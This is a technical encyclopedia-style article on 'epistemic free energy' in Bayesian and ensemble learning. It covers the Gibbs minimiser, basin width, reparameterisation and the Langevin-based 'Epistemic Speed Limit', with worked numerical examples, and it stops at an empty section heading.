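# Epistemic free energy: balancing loss against ensemble diversity in Bayesian and ensemble learning

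## What epistemic free energy is and where the term comes from

Epistemic free energy is a number that describes a collection of machine-learning models. It equals the models' average loss (roughly, how badly they do on the training data) minus a constant called the temperature times a measure of how spread out they are. The number is low when the models do well on average and remain varied. The name comes from *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) by Daisuke Okanohara, a researcher at the company Preferred Networks. Physicists have used the formula since the nineteenth century. Machine-learning researchers train models by minimising closely related formulas, but Okanohara does not propose training models this way.

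### The parts of the formula

Six terms recur throughout the subject.

- A model configuration, θ, is one complete setting of a model's parameters. For a straight line y = ax + b, the pair a = 2, b = 1 is one configuration; for a neural network, θ lists every weight.
- The objective, Φ(θ), is the loss of that configuration, usually its average error on the training data. If the line misses two data points by 1 and by 3, its mean squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5.
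- An ensemble distribution, q, gives each configuration a probability, for example one half to y = 2x + 1 and one half to y = 3x.
- Entropy, H[q], measures how spread out q is. For a finite list of configurations it is −Σ q log q, so an even spread over four configurations has entropy log 4 ≈ 1.39, and a q that puts everything on one configuration has entropy 0.
- KL divergence, KL(q‖π) = Σ q log(q/π), measures how far q is from a reference distribution π, and is zero only when they are equal. A 75–25 split has a divergence of about 0.13 from an even split.
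- Temperature, T, is the exchange rate between entropy and loss. At T = 0.1, one extra unit of entropy makes up for 0.1 of extra average loss.

Put together, the epistemic free energy of q is

$$F[q] = \mathbb{E}_q[\Phi] - T\,H[q].$$

E_q[Φ] is the average loss of configurations drawn from q. T·H[q] is subtracted, so it lowers F more when q is more spread out. To see how the two terms interact, suppose only three configurations exist, with losses 0.10, 0.12 and 0.50.

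| Distribution | Average loss | Entropy | F at T = 0.01 | F at T = 0.1 | F at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the best | 0.10 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Even over the best two | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.103 | 0.041 | −0.583 |
| Even over all three | 0.24 | 1.10 | 0.229 | 0.130 | −0.859 |

Each temperature has a different winner. At T = 1 the lowest F belongs to a distribution that gives a third of its weight to a clearly bad model, so a low free energy is no guarantee of good models. (None of these rows is the exact minimiser, which is the Gibbs distribution, with probabilities proportional to exp(−Φ/T).)

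Real parameters take continuous values, so the sum in the entropy becomes an integral. Entropy then depends on the units. Measuring one parameter in units ten times smaller adds log 10 ≈ 2.3 to H without changing the models. The absolute value of F therefore means little, though differences in F between two distributions over the same parameters are still meaningful. KL divergence does not depend on the units, because changing them alters q and π in the same way. A distribution concentrated on a single point has entropy minus infinity and therefore infinite F, so a single trained network has no useful epistemic free energy.

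### What Okanohara uses it for

Okanohara starts from a puzzle. Information theory contains results, such as the data processing inequality, on which no deterministic processing can add information to data. Yet training seems to produce abstractions that were not there before. His answer is that training happens in finite time and gives something up on the way: early on, many final networks are still within reach, and later most of them are not. To describe this he follows q from the start of training, q₀, to the end, q₁, and uses F to record how both average loss and entropy change. The drop in F splits into two parts:

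$$F[q_0] - F[q_1] = \big(\mathbb{E}_{q_0}[\Phi] - \mathbb{E}_{q_1}[\Phi]\big) - T\big(H[q_0] - H[q_1]\big).$$

If average loss falls from 2.0 to 0.5 while entropy falls by 6 units at T = 0.1, then F drops by 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. Okanohara calls this split purely definitional. It holds for any two distributions, so it is not evidence that the fall in entropy made the fall in loss possible.

Okanohara describes the role of these quantities as "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and writes that they define no learning objective. The abstract he posted on 24 January 2026 calls the drop in free energy a "bookkeeping quantity". He repeated the point in a conference talk on 9 March, *Learning as a Finite-Time Non-Equilibrium Process* (Okanohara, 2026). A note under the formula on one slide reads "This is not ELBO" and adds that it is not a Bayesian neural network either. The ELBO, or evidence lower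 bound, is the quantity that variational Bayesian methods maximise, and a Bayesian neural network holds a distribution of belief over its weights. However, the same slide glosses F as "Objective minimization under entropy regularization", which would normally describe a training goal. The paper is more careful, and the slide's wording is probably shorthand.

Okanohara has since narrowed his claims for the framework. In the September 2026 revision of the sequel, *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning Part II* (Okanohara, 2026), he limits the free-energy interpretation to an appendix about one idealised model of training and withdraws several earlier claims about why networks lose the ability to learn new tasks. He made these changes in response to counterexamples from a colleague, Akihito Sudo, and kept the definition of F the same.

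### Why people still treat it as an objective

Other researchers minimise the same expression on purpose. Jose and Simeone (2020), in *Free Energy Minimization*, write the general problem as choosing q to minimise average loss plus T times a penalty for how specific q is. Using negative entropy as the penalty gives exactly F, and using KL(q‖π) gives the version that Bayesian methods use, where π is a prior (a reference distribution fixed before anyone sees the data). They list several fields that share this problem, including maximum entropy modelling, generalised Bayesian inference, learning with hidden variables, and PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds how much worse a learned model can do on new data than on its training data.

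The versions with and without a prior are closer than they look. Expanding the KL divergence gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\Phi] + T\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_q[\Phi - T\log\pi] - T\,H[q].$$

So adding a prior means adding −T log π(θ) to the loss of each configuration and leaving the entropy term unchanged. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the added term is, up to a constant, proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is the penalty known as weight decay. If the prior is uniform over a finite list of configurations, the added term is constant, so the same q minimises the free energy with or without the prior.

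In variational inference, this formula is therefore a goal that researchers choose, while in Okanohara's paper it summarises what training did. But in the simplified model of training that Okanohara analyses (from which he also derives a "speed limit" on learning), F never rises over time, so training behaves as if F were its goal even though nobody set it as one.

### Three things a distribution over models can describe

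The symbol q looks the same in all of this work, but it can stand for quite different things.

The distribution q can describe the spread of outcomes across training runs. If you train the same network a thousand times, with different random starting weights and data orderings, q is the histogram of where the runs end up. Its probabilities are frequencies, and its entropy measures how much the result depends on chance. Okanohara uses q in this sense and writes that it does not represent subjective uncertainty or Bayesian belief.

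q can describe a belief about which parameters are right. A statistician fitting a line may think that one slope is correct without knowing which. In that case, q records how strongly the data support each candidate, and its entropy measures her uncertainty. In simple problems she can calculate q with pen and paper, without running a training procedure.

The distribution q can also describe a committee, in which every model is used at once and q gives the weight of each model's vote in a combined prediction. A committee need not involve uncertainty, since we can know its members exactly. Its users care about the error of the combined vote, but F does not contain that error, because E_q[Φ] averages the members' individual losses.

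One set of networks is often used for all three. Ten networks trained from ten random seeds are a sample of the spread across runs. Practitioners average their predictions, which makes them a committee, and then treat their disagreement as an estimate of what the data leave unknown, which is a statement about belief. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, disputes this last step with a small example. Inputs come in two types. All the training data are of type 0, where labels are coin flips. Every type 1 input has the same label, a hidden bit fixed beforehand by a single fair coin flip. However much type 0 data arrives, a rational belief about the type 1 label stays at 50–50, with entropy log 2, but seeing a single type 1 label reveals the bit.

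Young then proves that when training drives separately trained networks to the same ideal predictor, their disagreement shrinks to zero while the true uncertainty stays the same. When the networks instead fit one fixed dataset exactly, their disagreement is noise left over from the random starting weights. Its variance grows with the square of a scale that the experimenter picks, so it can change even though the data have not. In Young's experiments, the ensemble's uncertainty estimate fell by three orders of magnitude while the true uncertainty stayed flat. Young presents the two regimes as extremes with practice in between, and an ordinary ensemble might still carry some useful signal. But the proofs show that an argument about the spread across training runs does not automatically apply to belief.

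The vocabulary makes the confusion easy. In the literature that Young criticises, "epistemic" uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and so concerns belief, whereas Okanohara applies the word to a q that he says is not a belief. Conversely, *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) uses "ensemble learning" as the name of a variational Bayesian method that involves no committee of models. Active inference, a theory of perception and action, also has an "expected free energy" with an "epistemic" component that concerns seeking information, as in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning* (2025), but expected free energy is a different quantity from F.

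### Where the formula comes from

Hermann von Helmholtz and Josiah Willard Gibbs introduced free energy into thermodynamics in the 1870s and 1880s to determine how much work a system can do at constant temperature. The energy of a gas can drive a turbine if all its molecules move the same way, but only part of it is usable if they move randomly. The Helmholtz free energy F = E − TS gives the usable part, where E is the total energy, T the temperature and S the thermodynamic entropy.

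In 1957, Edwin Jaynes made the step from physics to inference with his principle of maximum entropy. Gottwald and Braun (2020) explain it with dice in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*. Suppose we know only that the average over many throws was 2 dots, where a fair die would give 3.5. Many distributions over the six faces fit that average. Jaynes's principle selects the one with the highest entropy, because the throws could have produced it in the largest number of ways. The resulting probabilities for one to six dots are roughly 0.48, 0.25, 0.14, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.02. We find them by turning the constraint on the average into a penalty and minimising the average number of dots minus T times the entropy, where T is the temperature, set so that the average comes out at 2.

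*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* brought the idea to neural networks in 1993. Ordinary training adjusts a single weight vector. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed training a Gaussian distribution over weight vectors, adjusting a mean and a variance for each weight to lower the expected error plus the KL divergence from a prior. They justified this sum as the length of a message that lets a receiver reconstruct the correct outputs. The sender communicates the weights and then the network's remaining errors, using random bits to pick precise weights from the distribution. Once the receiver has the correct outputs, he can rerun the learning algorithm to rebuild the distribution and recover those random bits, so they are subtracted from the message length. The length that remains for the weights is exactly the KL divergence. Less precise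 weights take fewer bits to send, but they add noise to the predictions, so the errors take more bits.

Apart from its sign and constants, this cost is an ELBO over parameters. So the reason Okanohara gives for "This is not ELBO", that F "is defined over parameter distribution", does not distinguish F from an ELBO. The difference is that Hinton and van Camp deliberately adjust q, while Okanohara's q is whatever distribution the training runs produce.

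In 1998, Radford Neal and Hinton's *A View of the EM Algorithm* extended the idea to expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting models when some variables are unobserved, such as which cluster each data point belongs to. EM alternates between two steps. One adjusts a distribution over the unobserved variables, and the other adjusts the model's parameters, which are a single point rather than a distribution. The paper showed that both steps increase the same function, which "resembles negative free energy".

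### Free energy as a trade-off and as a distance

Gottwald and Braun argue that this history has left two notions under one name. What they call free energy from constraints descends from Jaynes. It has two competing terms, loss and uncertainty, and the temperature sets how much of one to give up for the other. Variational free energy is the notion in Hinton's work. It measures how far a trial distribution q is from a reference function φ, which need not sum to one:

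$$F(q\,\|\,\varphi) = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{q}{\varphi}\right].$$

In Bayesian use, φ is the prior times the likelihood of the observed data, and the q that minimises the expression is the exact Bayesian posterior. Minimising it matches q to the reference without computing the reference's normalising sum, which is often intractable, and involves no trade-off. Gottwald and Braun add that one could design many other error measures with the same minimum, so the split into an "energy" and an "entropy" is partly an artefact of expanding the logarithm.

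The two are formally the same, since setting φ = exp(−Φ/T) turns the variational expression into E_q[Φ]/T − H[q], which is F[q]/T. They differ in what determines the temperature. In Jaynes's problem, the measured average determines T. In exact Bayesian inference, the laws of probability require T = 1 if Φ is the total negative log-likelihood and the formula includes the prior. Okanohara's F has the trade-off form, but his T is the strength of the random noise in training, so it is a property of the training procedure and would have to be measured.

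## Which distribution minimises it, and what the temperature does

For any given losses and temperature, one distribution has a lower free energy than all the others, so long as a certain sum is finite. It is the Gibbs distribution, in which a configuration's probability falls exponentially with its loss:

$$q^*(\theta) = \frac{e^{-\Phi(\theta)/T}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_\theta e^{-\Phi(\theta)/T}.$$

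Dividing by Z, which physicists call the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1. For continuous parameters, an integral replaces the sum.

### Deriving the minimiser

One way to find q* is to ask when no small change can lower F. Suppose we move a small amount of probability ε from configuration a to configuration b. The average loss changes by ε(Φ_b − Φ_a) and the entropy by ε(log q_a − log q_b), so F changes by

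$$\varepsilon\big[(\Phi_b + T\log q_b) - (\Phi_a + T\log q_a)\big].$$

If the bracket were not zero, moving probability in one direction or the other would lower F. So at the minimum, Φ + T log q must have the same value for every configuration, and solving for q gives a constant times exp(−Φ/T). Even high-loss configurations keep some probability. As q_b approaches zero, log q_b goes to minus infinity, so moving a small enough amount of probability to b always lowers F, however large its loss.

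To prove that q* really is the minimum, take the logarithm of its definition, which gives Φ = −T log q* − T log Z, and substitute this into F:

$$F[q] = \mathbb{E}_q[\Phi] + T\,\mathbb{E}_q[\log q] = -T\log Z + T\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*).$$

Only the last term depends on q, and it is positive unless q = q*, because log x ≤ x − 1 with equality only at x = 1. So q* is the only minimiser, its free energy is F[q*] = −T log Z, and for every other distribution

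$$F[q] = F[q^*] + T\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*).$$

The summary table of solutions in Jose and Simeone omits the factor T from the minimum, so the value it gives is correct only at T = 1.

We usually can't compute Z for a neural network. In *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, Maurer (2025) gives a rough example for a dataset like MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Only about 4 in 10⁴⁴ networks from the reference distribution have a training error below 0.001, so we couldn't estimate Z by sampling random networks. But as in variational inference, we can minimise F without knowing Z. If we search only a restricted family, such as Gaussians, the member with the lowest F also has the smallest KL(q‖q*).

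### The same identity as the Donsker–Varadhan formula

Statisticians usually meet this result in a form that already includes a prior π. For any function h of the configurations for which the left-hand side is finite,

$$\log \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{h}\big] = \max_q \big\{\mathbb{E}_q[h] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)\big\}.$$

Setting h = −Φ/T and multiplying by −T turns the right-hand side into the minimum of E_q[Φ] + T·KL(q‖π). *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives a two-line proof using the same KL identity.

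Several people found the formula independently. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) traces it to a theorem in Gibbs's 1902 book on statistical mechanics. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (Singh, Wongso and colleagues, 2025) points to an exercise in a 1959 book by Solomon Kullback, which covers finite lists. The probabilists Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan gave the general version in the 1970s, and the econometrician Arnold Zellner rediscovered it in 1988. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021), a physics work, presents the inequality F[q] ≥ −T log Z as the Gibbs variational principle.

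### Three hypotheses at four temperatures

Suppose there are three hypotheses, with losses 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50. At T = 0.1 their weights exp(−Φ/T) are e⁻¹, e⁻² and e⁻⁵, or 0.368, 0.135 and 0.007, which add up to Z = 0.510. Dividing by Z gives the probabilities in the second row.

| T | Probability of loss 0.10 | Probability of loss 0.20 | Probability of loss 0.50 | Average loss | Entropy | F[q*] |
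|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.132 | 0.645 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.239 | 1.085 | −0.846 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.264 | 1.098 | −10.721 |

We can check at T = 0.1 that the excess of F over its minimum is T times the KL divergence from q*. Putting all the probability on the best hypothesis gives F = 0.100, which is 0.033 above the minimum, and the divergence is log(1/0.72) ≈ 0.33. Spreading it evenly gives F = 0.157, which is 0.089 above the minimum, and the divergence is 0.89.

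Under q*, the ratio of two hypotheses' probabilities is exp(−gap/T), where the gap is the difference between their losses. The temperature therefore determines which differences in loss matter. The losses of the best two hypotheses differ by 0.1, which makes the better one about 22,000 times as probable as the other at T = 0.01, 2.7 times as probable at T = 0.1, and only 1% more probable at T = 10. Adding the same constant to every loss doesn't change q*, and multiplying every loss by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten.

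Raising T always raises both the average loss and the entropy of q*, unless all the losses are equal. The average loss rises at a rate of Var(Φ)/T², where Var(Φ) is the variance of the loss under q*. As in Jaynes's dice problem, q* also has the highest entropy possible for its average loss, because a distribution with the same average loss and more entropy would have a lower F. For example, no distribution over these three hypotheses with an average loss of 0.132 has an entropy above 0.645. Changing the temperature therefore moves q* along the frontier of best trade-offs between loss and entropy, but someone still has to choose a point on it. F[q*] can't guide that choice, because it falls as T rises whenever the entropy is positive. The −10.721 in the last row therefore does not mean that T = 10 is a good choice.

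q* has an exponential shape because entropy is the measure of spread. Jose and Simeone also solve the problem with half the squared distance between q and a reference distribution as the penalty. If the reference is uniform and T = 0.2, the three hypotheses get probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and exactly 0, whereas the Gibbs distribution gives 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Giving bad configurations zero probability can be useful, and *The Bayesian Learning Rule Beyond KL Geometry* (Sklaviadis, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds training algorithms on penalties that allow it. The paper also shows that the KL penalty is the only one for which the minimum equals −log Z for every possible loss (at T = 1).

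### Why wide basins can beat deep ones

With continuous parameters, many neighbouring configurations can have almost the same loss, and their probabilities add up. Near the bottom of a one-dimensional basin the loss is roughly Φ₀ + ½kx², where x is the distance from the bottom and k is the curvature. Then exp(−Φ/T) is a bell curve with standard deviation √(T/k). Taking −T times the logarithm of the area under it gives the free energy of the basin as a whole:

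$$F_{\text{basin}} = \Phi_0 - \frac{T}{2}\log\frac{2\pi T}{k}.$$

A wide basin with loss 0.05 and curvature 1 holds more probability than a sharp one with loss 0 and curvature 100 if the temperature T is high enough. The free energy of the wide basin minus that of the sharp one is 0.05 − (T/2) log 100, or about 0.05 − 2.30T, which is negative above T ≈ 0.022. The wide basin's share of the probability is 6% at T = 0.01 and 79% at T = 0.05.

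The effect grows quickly with the number of parameters. With ten parameters, and curvature 100 in every direction of one basin and 1 in every direction of the other, the entropy difference is ten times as large as in one dimension and the threshold falls to about 0.0022. At T = 0.01, where the wide basin had only 6% of the probability in one dimension, it outweighs the sharp one by 67 million to one. In general the threshold is 2ΔΦ / log(det H_sharp / det H_wide), where ΔΦ is the difference in loss and each H is a basin's matrix of second derivatives. Directions in which both basins are equally curved do not affect the threshold, so a network with a billion parameters does not necessarily have a threshold a billion times lower.

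The probability density is still highest at the bottom of the sharp basin. At T = 0.05, it is 2.7 times as high there as at the bottom of the wide basin, even though the wide basin contains four times as much total probability.

If the two basins are equally deep, the wider one gets more of the probability however low the temperature is. As T approaches zero, each basin's share becomes proportional to 1/√(det H), according to a proposition in *Finite-Nudge Equilibrium Propagation in Thermal Ensembles* (2025). In one dimension, curvatures of 100 and 1 give shares of 9% and 91%. At exactly zero temperature, the preference for wider basins can vanish. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) describes a toy system whose angle is uniformly distributed without noise but favours flatter angles with noise.

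The calculation above includes only training loss and volume, so by itself it gives no reason to expect the wide basin to do better on new data. Researchers often associate flat minima with good generalisation, and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) attributes that link to "local entropy", the volume of low-loss configurations around a solution. But in the experiments in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), sharp and flat models both generalise perfectly on some synthetic tasks, and the sharper models generalise better in some larger settings.

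### Entropy depends on how the parameters are written

The main technical flaw of F as Okanohara defines it is that, for continuous parameters, its minimiser depends on the coordinates. A change of units is harmless here, since it adds the same constant to the entropy of every q, but a nonlinear change of variables is not. If we replace θ with ψ = φ(θ), the density spreads out where φ is steep and bunches up where it is shallow, and

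$$H_\psi[q] = H_\theta[q] + \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log|\varphi'(\theta)|\big].$$

The extra term depends on q, so it can change which distribution has the lowest free energy.

If a model has one parameter w between 0 and 1, and every value fits the data equally well, minimising F means maximising entropy. This gives the uniform distribution over w, so the probability that w is below ½ is ½. If the same model is written in terms of u = w², maximising entropy gives the uniform distribution over u instead. Since w is below ½ only when u is below ¼, the probability that w is below ½ is now ¼, even though the models, losses and temperature are the same.

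We can remove the wide basin's advantage in the same way. Curvature falls with the square of the stretch factor, so if we stretch the coordinates tenfold around only the sharp basin, its curvature drops from 100 to 1. Every model still makes the same predictions, but the two basins are now equally wide, so the one with the lower loss holds more probability at every temperature.

The same problem arises in physics. Maximising entropy at a fixed average energy over the x, y and z components of a gas molecule's velocity gives the correct distribution, the Maxwell distribution. Dunkel, Talkner and Hänggi, in *Relative entropy, Haar measures and relativistic canonical velocity distributions*, repeat the calculation with speed and two angles as the variables. The resulting distribution lacks a factor of v² sin θ, where v is the speed and θ here is the angle from the vertical axis. It therefore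 makes zero the most likely speed and concentrates the molecules' directions around the vertical axis, even though the choice of that axis is arbitrary.

Machine learning practitioners often change variables, for example by training the logarithm of a variance instead of the variance, or by splitting a weight vector into a length and a direction. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) shows that common measures of flatness change under these rewritings because people implicitly assume that the ordinary distance between parameter vectors is the right one. The paper proposes writing down the distance rule (the metric) and converting it along with everything else. In the stretched coordinates above, the metric becomes 1/100, and dividing the new curvature of 1 by it recovers the original curvature of 100.

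### From entropy to divergence from a prior

Replacing −H[q] with KL(q‖π) solves the problem for the free energy itself. The minimiser becomes

$$q^*(\theta) = \frac{\pi(\theta)\,e^{-\Phi(\theta)/T}}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{-\Phi/T}]},$$

which is Bayes' rule when T = 1 and Φ is the total negative log-likelihood. A nonlinear change of variables leaves KL divergence alone, just as a change of units does, and Strimmer (2026), in *From Physics to Statistics*, gives this as a general property of entropy relative to a prior. In the example with w and u, suppose both colleagues adopt a prior that is uniform over w. In terms of u its density is 1/(2√u), which is higher for small u, and both now find that w is below ½ with a probability of ½.

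Without a prior, there may also be no minimiser. Many neural networks use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. In such a network, we can double all the weights going into a hidden layer and halve all the weights coming out of it without changing the predictions. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) use this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to prove that, in networks with one hidden layer, the region of nearly constant loss around any minimum with non-zero weight matrices has infinite volume. Z is therefore infinite at every temperature. An ensemble can keep spreading through this region, gaining entropy with almost no increase in loss, so F has no lower limit. With a prior that adds up to 1, Z cannot exceed exp(−Φ_min/T), where Φ_min is the lowest loss, so a minimiser exists as long as the loss is bounded below.

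But q* now depends on the prior, and at high temperatures it approaches π instead of a uniform distribution. A configuration with zero prior probability keeps zero probability no matter how well it fits. A less extreme prior can still change which basin holds more probability. Suppose the prior is a broad Gaussian centred on the sharp basin from the earlier example. The wide basin is ten times wider, but this advantage disappears if the prior density there is ten times lower, which happens about 2.1 prior standard deviations from the centre. Beyond that distance, the sharp basin holds more probability at any temperature low enough for the basins to stay distinct.

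Maurer measures the width of a basin by how much prior probability it contains. Critics of flatness object that reparameterising the model can make a wide minimum narrow. He replies that the prior must be transformed along with the parameters, which leaves the prior probability of each basin unchanged. This is correct, but it makes the width of a basin depend on the choice of prior.

Dropping the prior doesn't avoid the choice either. Bare entropy is, up to a constant, the negative KL divergence from a uniform distribution over whichever coordinates we use, so the colleague who preferred u had in effect adopted a prior proportional to w. *Of dice and men. Subjective priors, gauge invariance, and nonequilibrium thermodynamics* (2013) argues that a uniform prior is as subjective as any other. Symmetry can narrow the options, but the result depends on which symmetry we require. For a gas of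 particles moving near the speed of light, Dunkel and colleagues obtain one equilibrium distribution if the reference must stay the same when all momenta shift by a constant, and another if it must satisfy the symmetry of special relativity. The two differ by a factor of one over the particle's energy.

Okanohara has a reason to prefer one set of coordinates. His model of training adds random noise of equal strength to every parameter, and that noise alone would spread the runs evenly over those parameters. If we trained the logarithm of a variance instead of the variance itself, the same noise would spread the runs differently. So bare entropy suits his idealised model if we measure it in the coordinates where the noise is even. For a real optimiser, whose noise is stronger in some directions than in others, the right reference distribution is an empirical question.

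## Training as movement toward lower free energy, and the speed limit derived from it

Okanohara models training as gradient descent with random noise in every step. The distribution of training runs then moves towards the Gibbs distribution, and F falls at a rate that we can calculate exactly. From that rate he derives a speed limit, the minimum entropy production needed to move the distribution a given distance in a given time. The mathematics is sound, and most of it predates his paper. The lessons he draws from it about curricula, forgetting and the growth of intelligence mostly do not follow.

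### From one noisy run to a moving distribution

Ordinary gradient descent changes the parameters by a small step h in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With noise, the step becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - h\,\nabla\Phi(\theta) + \sqrt{2Th}\;\xi.$$

Here ∇Φ is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss in each parameter, and ξ is a fresh random draw from a standard normal distribution for each parameter. The temperature T sets the strength of the noise. The square root of h appears because the variances of independent draws add up. One unit of training time contains 1/h steps, and each adds a variance of 2Th, so the noise adds a variance of 2T per unit of time however small the steps are. As h shrinks to zero, the rule turns into the Langevin equation,

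$$d\theta = -\nabla\Phi(\theta)\,dt + \sqrt{2T}\,dW,$$

where dW stands for the noise. Physicists use the same equation for a small particle that a force pulls downhill while molecules knock it about.

The Langevin equation describes a single run. If we start very many runs from different initial weights, their histogram is q, and it changes according to the Fokker–Planck equation:

$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial t} = \nabla\!\cdot(q\,\nabla\Phi) + T\,\Delta q.$$

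The first term moves probability downhill. The second spreads it out, because Δq (the sum of the second derivatives of q) is positive in the dips of the histogram and negative at its peaks.

Take a model with one parameter and the loss Φ = θ²/2. If the parameter values across runs start with a Gaussian distribution, the distribution stays Gaussian. After time t, its mean has shrunk by a factor of e⁻ᵗ. Noise adds to the variance at a rate of 2T, and the slope of the loss reduces it at a rate of twice its current value, so the variance settles at T. With T = 0.1, a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 become 0.74 and 0.22 after one unit of time.

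The two terms of the Fokker–Planck equation combine into one, because Δq = ∇·(q∇log q):

$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial t} = -\nabla\!\cdot(q\,v), \qquad v = -\nabla(\Phi + T\log q).$$

This is the equation for a fluid of density q that flows with velocity v. Individual runs jitter, but the histogram changes as if every run moved smoothly with velocity v. The part of v that comes from T log q pushes runs from crowded regions to emptier ones. Under the Gibbs distribution, Φ + T log q has the same value everywhere, so v is zero and the histogram stops changing, although every run keeps moving.

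### F falls at the rate of entropy production

Adding a little probability at θ changes F by Φ + T log q at that point, plus a constant that cancels because the total probability stays at 1. The rate of change of F is therefore the integral of (Φ + T log q) times ∂q/∂t. Substituting the flow equation and integrating by parts, which requires q to fall off fast enough far away, gives

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \int q\,v\cdot\nabla(\Phi + T\log q)\,d\theta = -\int q\,\|v\|^2\,d\theta = -\sigma.$$

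So F falls at a rate equal to the mean squared speed of the flow, and it can never rise in this model. Okanohara calls this rate, σ, the entropy production rate and its total over training, Σ, the entropy production. The drop in F between two moments equals the entropy production between them.

The ensemble's own entropy usually falls during training, but entropy production in stochastic thermodynamics, the physics of small fluctuating systems, also counts the entropy that a system's heat adds to its surroundings, as *Refined Second Law of Thermodynamics for fast random processes* (Aurell, Gawędzki and colleagues, 2012) sets out. In the Gaussian example, the average loss falls by 2.12 in one unit of time and the entropy falls by 0.75. A physical particle that did this would release 2.12 of heat, which at T = 0.1 would raise the entropy of its surroundings by 21.2. The total entropy would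 therefore rise by about 20.4, which is Σ/T with Σ = 2.04. In a neural network, T is unrelated to the temperature of the chip, and a footnote in Okanohara's paper separates his usage from the physical one that involves heat.

Mathematicians already knew that F decreases under the Fokker–Planck equation. Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto (1998), in *The Variational Formulation of the Fokker-Planck Equation*, proved that q follows the steepest descent of F. Which descent is steepest depends on how we measure the distance between distributions, and their result uses the Wasserstein distance W2. W2 is the square root of the smallest mean squared distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. For two Gaussians in one dimension, W2² is the squared difference between their means plus the squared difference between their standard deviations.

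Jordan and his co-authors build the descent out of small steps. Each step moves to the distribution that minimises ½W2² + h·F, where W2 is the distance from the current distribution, so it lowers F but is penalised for the distance it covers. In the Gaussian example with h = 0.1, one step moves the mean from 2 to 2/1.1, or about 1.82, and the exact equation gives 1.81. As h shrinks, the sequence converges to the solution of the Fokker–Planck equation. The proof requires a smooth, non-negative loss whose gradient does not grow faster than the loss itself. It does not require a Gibbs distribution to exist, so it also covers cases where the runs spread out for ever.

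### The Epistemic Speed Limit

Something that covers a distance of 2 in one unit of time at a steady speed has an average squared speed of 4. If it spends half the time at speed 1 and half at speed 3, it covers the same distance, but its average squared speed is 5. For a given distance and time, varying the speed always raises the average squared speed, and so does taking a detour. The integral of squared speed over time is therefore at least d²/t for anything that covers a distance d in time t.

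Applying this to every part of the flowing histogram and averaging shows that Σ is at least the mean squared distance moved, divided by t. That mean cannot be smaller than W2², which is by definition the smallest possible. So

$$\Sigma \;\ge\; \frac{W_2(q_0, q_t)^2}{t}.$$

Over one unit of time, the entropy production Σ is at least W2². Okanohara calls this bound the Epistemic Speed Limit. In his model, Σ equals the fall in F, so F must fall by at least W2²/t over a time t. Halving the time for the same change doubles this minimum.

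We can check this on the Gaussian example. After one unit of time F has fallen from 2.36 to 0.31, a drop of 2.04. The mean has moved by 1.26 and the standard deviation has shrunk from 1 to 0.47, so W2² = 1.60 + 0.28 = 1.88. The same calculation for other durations gives:

| Training time t | Fall in F (= Σ) | Minimum, W2²/t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.435 | 0.435 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.04 | 1.88 | 1.09 |
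| 3 | 2.33 | 1.36 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.33 | 0.45 | 5.2 |

The bound is nearly exact at first and becomes loose later. The mean starts at a speed of 2 and slows to 0.74 after one unit of time, whereas covering the same distance in the same time with the smallest drop in F would take a steady speed of 1.26. By t = 3 the runs have almost stopped and F has almost stopped falling, but the minimum drop required by the bound keeps shrinking in proportion to 1/t. The speed limit is therefore a weak constraint on training that has nearly converged.

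The inequality also implies that a run producing entropy D in time t can move no further than √(tD). With D = 2.04 and t = 1, this limit is 1.43, and the actual distance is 1.37. The February 2026 version of the sequel gives the limit as √(2D), where the first paper implies √D. The extra factor of 2 would be correct if entropy production were half the squared speed. Since √(2D) is larger, the bound still holds but is looser than necessary, and Okanohara uses the tighter form in his September revision.

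The paper also combines the bound with the split of F into loss and entropy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_0}[\Phi] - \mathbb{E}_{q_t}[\Phi] \;\ge\; \frac{W_2(q_0,q_t)^2}{t} + T\big(H[q_0] - H[q_t]\big).$$

This inequality sets a minimum improvement in loss for runs that move a given distance, but it does not determine how far they must move to achieve a given improvement. For example, going from θ = 2 to 0 lowers the loss θ²/2 by 2, and going from θ = 0.2 to 0 lowers the loss 50θ² by the same amount over a squared distance a hundred times smaller. Okanohara gets the inequality backwards on a slide in the March 2026 talk, where he takes it to show that better performance requires movement through parameter space.

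### Earlier versions of the same limit

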